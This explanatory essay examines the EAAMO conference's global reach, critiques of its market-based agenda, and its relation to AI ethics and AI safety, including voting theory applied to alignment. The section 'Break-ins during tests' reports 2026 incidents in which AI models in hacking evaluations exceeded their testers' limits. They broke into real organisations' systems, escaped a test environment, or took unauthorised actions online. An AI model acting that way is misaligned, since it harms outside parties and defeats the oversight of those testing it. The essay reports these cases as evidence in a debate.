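The 2024 conference took place in San Luis Potosí and was the first EAAMO meeting outside the United States. Participants in a hackathon there worked on breast cancer care, and EAAMO signed a long-term agreement with the city government. EAAMO's *Call for Proposals* lists the other hosts up to 2025 as George Mason University, Boston University and the University of Pittsburgh, and Munich followed in 2026. One of the five in-person meetings has therefore been in the Global South. FAccT also met in the Global South in 2024, in Rio de Janeiro.

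Travel is a barrier even with a grant. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) urges AIES and FAccT to create special tracks for research on the Global South and to let people publish without attending in person, because visas and flights are expensive and hard to arrange. In 2025 EAAMO tried a different solution, running parallel events in Cape Town, hosted by the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences, and in Oxford, according to its *Newsletter #4* (2025). Both joined the 150 people in Pittsburgh by video for a networking hour. Language remains an obstacle because EAAMO accepts submissions only in English, which it hopes to change.

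None of this shows whom EAAMO's papers study. Nobody appears to have repeated Septiandri and colleagues' count for EAAMO, or to have counted its authors by country. As a rough check, only one of the 32 talk titles in EAAMO's *Schedule* (2025) names a place in the Global South. That talk, "Africa Health Check" by Charles Nimo, Irfan Essa and Michael Best, tests medical language models for cultural bias. Counting titles underestimates such work, because a title need not name the place studied. The title of a talk on measuring poverty from social media posts, for example, names no place.

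"Africa Health Check" is also a test of AI models for bias, which would fit easily at FAccT. Its authors chose the non-archival option, so a count based on EAAMO's proceedings would miss it. Two of the five virtual posters also named places or languages in the Global South. In one of them, Yusuf Abdulakeem Ademola studied what determines access to cooking fuels among rural households in south-west Nigeria. That topic is much closer to the 2018 agenda, but the work was a poster rather than a paper.

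EAAMO's online talks offer better examples. In one, according to EAAMO, the economist Francisco Gallego presented a randomised trial with more than 80,000 families in Peru during the pandemic. The researchers phoned some families and encouraged them to watch a short television drama about the benefits of education, which included facts about wages and financial aid. Fewer students from those families dropped out of school in 2021, and the effect was especially strong in schools with more poverty and higher dropout rates. Like the Ugandan farmers, these students lacked information rather than being subject to a biased decision. But the organisers choose the invited speakers, so the talks reflect their priorities rather than the usual topics of EAAMO papers. The evidence so far for EAAMO's wider global reach comes from how it is organised, not from its papers.

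### Markets and colonialism as givens

Reiber (2026), in *Working towards a dialectical understanding of the political ideology within technological projects*, criticises Abebe and Goldner's 2018 agenda for MD4SG because it discusses poverty in developing countries without mentioning colonialism and treats housing as something people buy and sell. Reiber analyses a project's politics by what it values, which constraints it accepts as real and how it plans to act. By this account, MD4SG values access, efficiency and opportunity, accepts markets and self-interested behaviour as facts of life, and acts by designing technology. On this reading, the agenda leaves no room for structural change or collective action.

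Kudu fits this description well. If it works, a farmer gets a better price this season, but she gains no land and no influence over how the market works. Reiber is also right that the article never mentions colonialism.

Other parts of the critique go too far. Reiber writes that the agenda does not even discuss the structural conditions behind the harms it addresses, but Abebe and Goldner refer to systemic discrimination in hiring and warn that automated tools can deepen inequality and do nothing about the housing shortage. Much of their housing section concerns public housing and waiting lists, where officials ration homes by rules rather than by price. Mechanism design also does not have to assume that people are selfish. A designer can want a school-matching rule to be safe against strategic families and still believe that most families are honest.

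Reiber's paper is a short workshop paper that examines only the 2018 article. Abebe, Solon Barocas and colleagues addressed a similar criticism in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, a 2020 FAT* paper. They acknowledged the charge that much technical work on fairness treats bad features of the status quo as fixed, but argued that computing can help even those who want fundamental change. It can measure a social problem, force people to state exactly what a policy is for, show what technology cannot fix, and draw public attention to an old injustice that a new system has made visible.

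None of these roles requires technology to be the remedy. A database of evictions, for example, could help tenants campaign for rent control as easily as it could help a city improve its waiting list. This is a good answer to the claim that technical work must leave the structure of society alone, but it doesn't show that MD4SG's own projects have helped change that structure.

EAAMO's current mission statement is more political than the 2018 agenda. EAAMO aims to put the interests of marginalised groups "at the foundation" of systems that allocate resources, and concedes that traditional mathematical tools cannot capture those groups' perspectives. It also wants to reduce imbalances of power, but it mainly means imbalances in who does research, and its remedy is a more inclusive research community. That remedy might not resolve Reiber's complaint that the agenda takes markets and the legacy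 of colonialism as given, because a more diverse set of researchers could do the same.

The working groups give a similar impression. One works on decolonising the science and engineering curriculum, so it does address colonialism. According to EAAMO, its recent paper evaluates computing courses at US universities for their attention to justice and historical inequities, using language models to act as instructors and outside reviewers. Reiber could fairly call this a technical fix. Another group spent autumn 2025 on automated decisions in Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes, and on how local governments buy AI. That work deals with institutions and power, but in the United States. MD4SG once had groups on development and on Latin America and the Caribbean, but by September 2025 EAAMO listed their leaders only among its past organisers.

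## EAAMO between AI ethics and AI safety

EAAMO's work on Medicaid, housing and schools is close to AI ethics, which focuses on injustice and the harms that deployed systems cause now. AI safety focuses on preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control as AI grows more capable. Researchers in the two fields compete for money, attention and influence over policy. EAAMO's methods might be useful to both fields, because both need ways to combine conflicting preferences and deal with people who gain by breaking the rules.

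### Two complaints

Critics on the ethics side complain that catastrophic risk is a distraction. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes their argument that money, talent and attention go to unlikely disasters while people already harmed by algorithms have to wait.

Whether this is true depends on where the resources would otherwise have gone. A donor who worries about human extinction might switch from funding AI safety to funding pandemic prevention, which would not help people rejected by a hiring algorithm. The argument is stronger for political attention, since a parliament that spends a year on a law about rogue AI has less time for one about welfare algorithms.

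Engineers, for their part, complain that ethics researchers ask for "justice" or "inclusivity" without telling developers what to change in a model or its training. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. Some ethics research is open to this charge, but much of it isn't. Equality of opportunity, for example, is an exact formula, and Kasy and Abebe objected that such formulas cover too little. Other advice is precise but doesn't concern the model. A city can easily adopt a rule that anyone refused a benefit may appeal to a human official within 30 days, even though no engineer could train that rule into a classifier.

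### Break-ins during tests

The distraction argument also assumes that the risks studied in AI safety are speculative, which became harder to maintain in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models, during tests of their hacking ability, reached the internet and broke into the systems of three real organisations. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic later found a fourth case. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic's first search, of 141,000 transcripts, had missed it, and a wider search of 481 million found no more.

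In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on released versions. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment, and has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate with access to transcripts and staff.

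Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses a separate case that a configuration error can't explain. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

These cases show that loss of control is not purely hypothetical. They are much weaker evidence about the chance of a catastrophe, since a model that takes an assigned hacking exercise too far is very different from one that resists being shut down. They also resemble the harms that AI ethics studies. In the misconfigured tests, companies made a mistake, outsiders who had never agreed to take part were exposed to it, and someone now has to decide who is accountable.

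### How wide the gap is

Two studies have tried to measure the divide between AI ethics and AI safety. In one, Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences, including FAccT and AIES. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They mapped co-authorship among researchers with more than one paper and found that 83.1% of the ties connected two safety researchers or two ethics researchers.

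The 83.1% figure is less striking than it looks. Roytburg and Miller describe it as ties between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but by their own definitions no tie could then cross the divide. If two people write a safety paper together, it is on both their records, so neither can be a pure ethics author. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% had a "mixed" record, with keywords from both sides, and Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned some of them to one side. Their method also pushes the figure up, because they label authors by their papers, so two people who have only written with each other always get the same label.

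Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this dependence comes from the shape of the network rather than the split between safety and ethics. Distance is better evidence of a divide, since only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other through five or fewer links, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

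*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) studies what AI ethics and AI safety papers say about each other's field. The ethics sample contains all 1,775 papers in the FAccT and AIES proceedings up to July 2025. AI safety has no comparable conference, so the 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each available paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measures how directly the paper addresses the other field's positions, and integration measures how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high.

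| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scores can't detect a refusal. A paper on how badly cameras recognise dark-skinned faces would count as disengaged even though it has no reason to discuss rogue AI. Most papers in any two neighbouring fields might also count as disengaged, but the study doesn't examine another pair.

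The scores are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, and their initial agreement with the model was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed and changed their scores if persuaded. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but these higher figures are not an independent check.

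The 163 papers outside the disengaged group are more informative. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing outright, though only 1.5% of ethics papers did so. The fields engaged with each other most directly on value alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on the right values. About a quarter of the bridging papers and three eighths of the confrontational ones dealt with how models learn from human preferences, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. The bridging papers use safety methods to work on ethical questions, such as whose values a model should follow. The confrontational ones express doubt that anyone can combine contested values into a single target.

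Neither study includes EAAMO, so its position has to be judged from its calls and programmes.

### Safety at EAAMO

EAAMO's first call for research papers, in 2021, did not mention safety. By 2023 EAAMO was asking for work on reducing "inequitable and unsafe outcomes", and its topics included safety in "allocative and representational systems", which distribute things or portray people. The 2026 call kept that topic and "unsafe economic and social outcomes" in its list, but its opening statement no longer mentioned unsafe outcomes. An unsafe outcome in this sense need not involve AI, and could be a family being placed in dangerous housing.

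EAAMO also added "AI and algorithm evaluation" as a topic in its 2026 call and put AI evaluation in the name of its empirical track. The change is smaller than it looks, because the track already covered evaluations of algorithms in 2023. EAAMO doesn't mention alignment or the control of AI systems in the call.

AIES, the other conference with a 2026 deadline in May, was much more explicit. Its call for papers, *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026), lists the control and safety of AI, value alignment, and "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems whose work is too extensive or difficult for people to check unaided. This also complicates Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's comparison, because they count every AIES paper as ethics, including any on these subjects.

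EAAMO's papers come closer to AI safety than its calls do. Four of the 32 titles on the 2025 list refer to AI safety or to alignment between people and AI:

- "Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences", whose authors include Rediet Abebe
- "Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences"
- "The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation", by Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari
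- "Anti-Regulatory AI: How 'AI Safety' is Leveraged Against Regulatory Oversight", by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge

EAAMO lists the first three papers as non-archival, so only the last is in the proceedings. Judging by its title, it is about the misuse of safety as an argument against regulation.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers also share a concern with whether evaluations measure what they are supposed to measure. In 2025, Tom Sühr and colleagues presented a paper that challenges the validity of personality tests for language models. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that, outside the disengaged group, about three quarters of the papers from each side dealt with the evidence behind claims about AI systems, which was the most common theme. But no title in EAAMO's 2025 schedule mentions deception by models, loss of control or resistance to attack.

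The organisers' aims are closer to AI ethics than to AI safety. EAAMO's stated vision is a future in which algorithms and resource allocation systems properly account for the preferences of historically marginalised groups and the barriers they face. Accounting for preferences is also a central problem in AI alignment, although most alignment researchers don't start with marginalised groups.

### Voting on values

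Vincent Conitzer's talk at the 2017 MD4SG workshop was about voting on how to trade harms against each other, a problem that alignment researchers now face. For example, three people might compare the harm of burning a litre of petrol, throwing away a bag of rubbish and clearing a square metre of forest.

| | Bags as bad as one litre | Square metres as bad as one bag | Square metres as bad as one litre |
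|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Leo | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ines | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The median answers are inconsistent even though each person's answers are consistent. According to the medians, a litre is as bad as two bags and a bag is as bad as two square metres. A litre should therefore be as bad as four square metres, but the median answer is three. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, deals with contradictions of this kind.

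In 2024 Conitzer and co-authors applied social choice theory to AI in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), they argue that people will keep disagreeing, so developers should choose a principled way to combine their views instead of looking for one true preference.

Developers already combine people's views, though they usually don't think of it as voting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

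Adding a near-copy of one answer can change which answer this procedure scores highest. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the developer adds a clumsier copy of B that everyone ranks just below the original. If raters compare every pair equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of the time against A but always beats its copy, so it wins 70% overall. A standard reward model would score B highest, even though most raters still prefer A to both versions of B. Voting theorists call this well-known problem a failure of clone independence, and some voting rules avoid it.

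Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Suppose 60 users slightly prefer short answers and would each gain 1 unit of wellbeing from them, while 40 users need detailed answers and would each gain 3. Short answers win the comparisons by 60 to 40, but detailed ones would add twice as much to social welfare, 120 units against 60. The remedy is to collect more information, such as how strongly people feel or which kind of user made each comparison.

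Mechanism design is useful when raters have a reason to misreport. Suppose five people say how cautious a model should be, from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the developer uses the average, 4.6, the person who wants 8 can raise it to 5 by saying 10. If the developer uses the median, 4, her exaggeration doesn't change the result. The median works for a single scale. For choices among three or more options with no natural order, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that any deterministic voting rule under which each option can win either lets one person decide the outcome or sometimes rewards lying.

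This research also appears outside EAAMO. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites 2026 papers from EC, where MD4SG held its first workshop, and from several large machine learning conferences. Funders concerned with AI safety support some of this research. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which applies a voting rule to AI evaluation, lists grants from the Cooperative AI Foundation and Coefficient Giving, as well as several from the US National Science Foundation.

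### What a voting rule can't settle

A voting rule combines the preferences of the people who take part. If a company recruits its raters in two rich countries, a better rule will represent those raters better, but it won't improve representation for anyone else. EAAMO's concern with access is relevant because people without internet access or a widely spoken language are the least likely to be asked. Even a perfectly representative vote could let a majority impose its prejudices on a minority. A developer can give the minority's views more weight or exclude some rights from the vote, but then someone has to choose the weights or the rights, as in the welfare approach to fairness.

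Safety researchers raise a different objection, that social choice helps decide what an AI system should aim at but doesn't ensure that the system will do it. For example, it was clear without a vote that Claude should not break into a stranger's computers. Mechanism design doesn't easily fill this gap either, because it assumes that participants act within the rules, even when they lie. A school-matching rule can remove a family's reason to misreport its preferences, but it can't stop someone from hacking the school's database. Similarly, the models in the 2026 incidents in effect acted outside the setup that their testers had designed.

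Mechanism design can help more with the incentives of the companies that build AI. Suppose two companies can each either test a new model for another month or release it now. If both test, each earns 10. If both release, each earns 6, because accidents put customers off. If only one releases, it earns 14 and the other earns 4. Each company earns more by releasing, whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both tested than if both released. A fine of more than 4 for skipping the test would make testing the better choice in every case, if a regulator could detect the violation and collect the money.

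Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that papers on AI races largely agree that competition undermines safety precautions. They disagree mainly about whether cooperation between developers and states can be made credible and enforceable. That is a mechanism design question, and the same tools apply whether developers use extra testing time to check for racial bias or for dangerous hacking skills. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's paper on weak safety regulation suggests that EAAMO's researchers have begun to work on this question.
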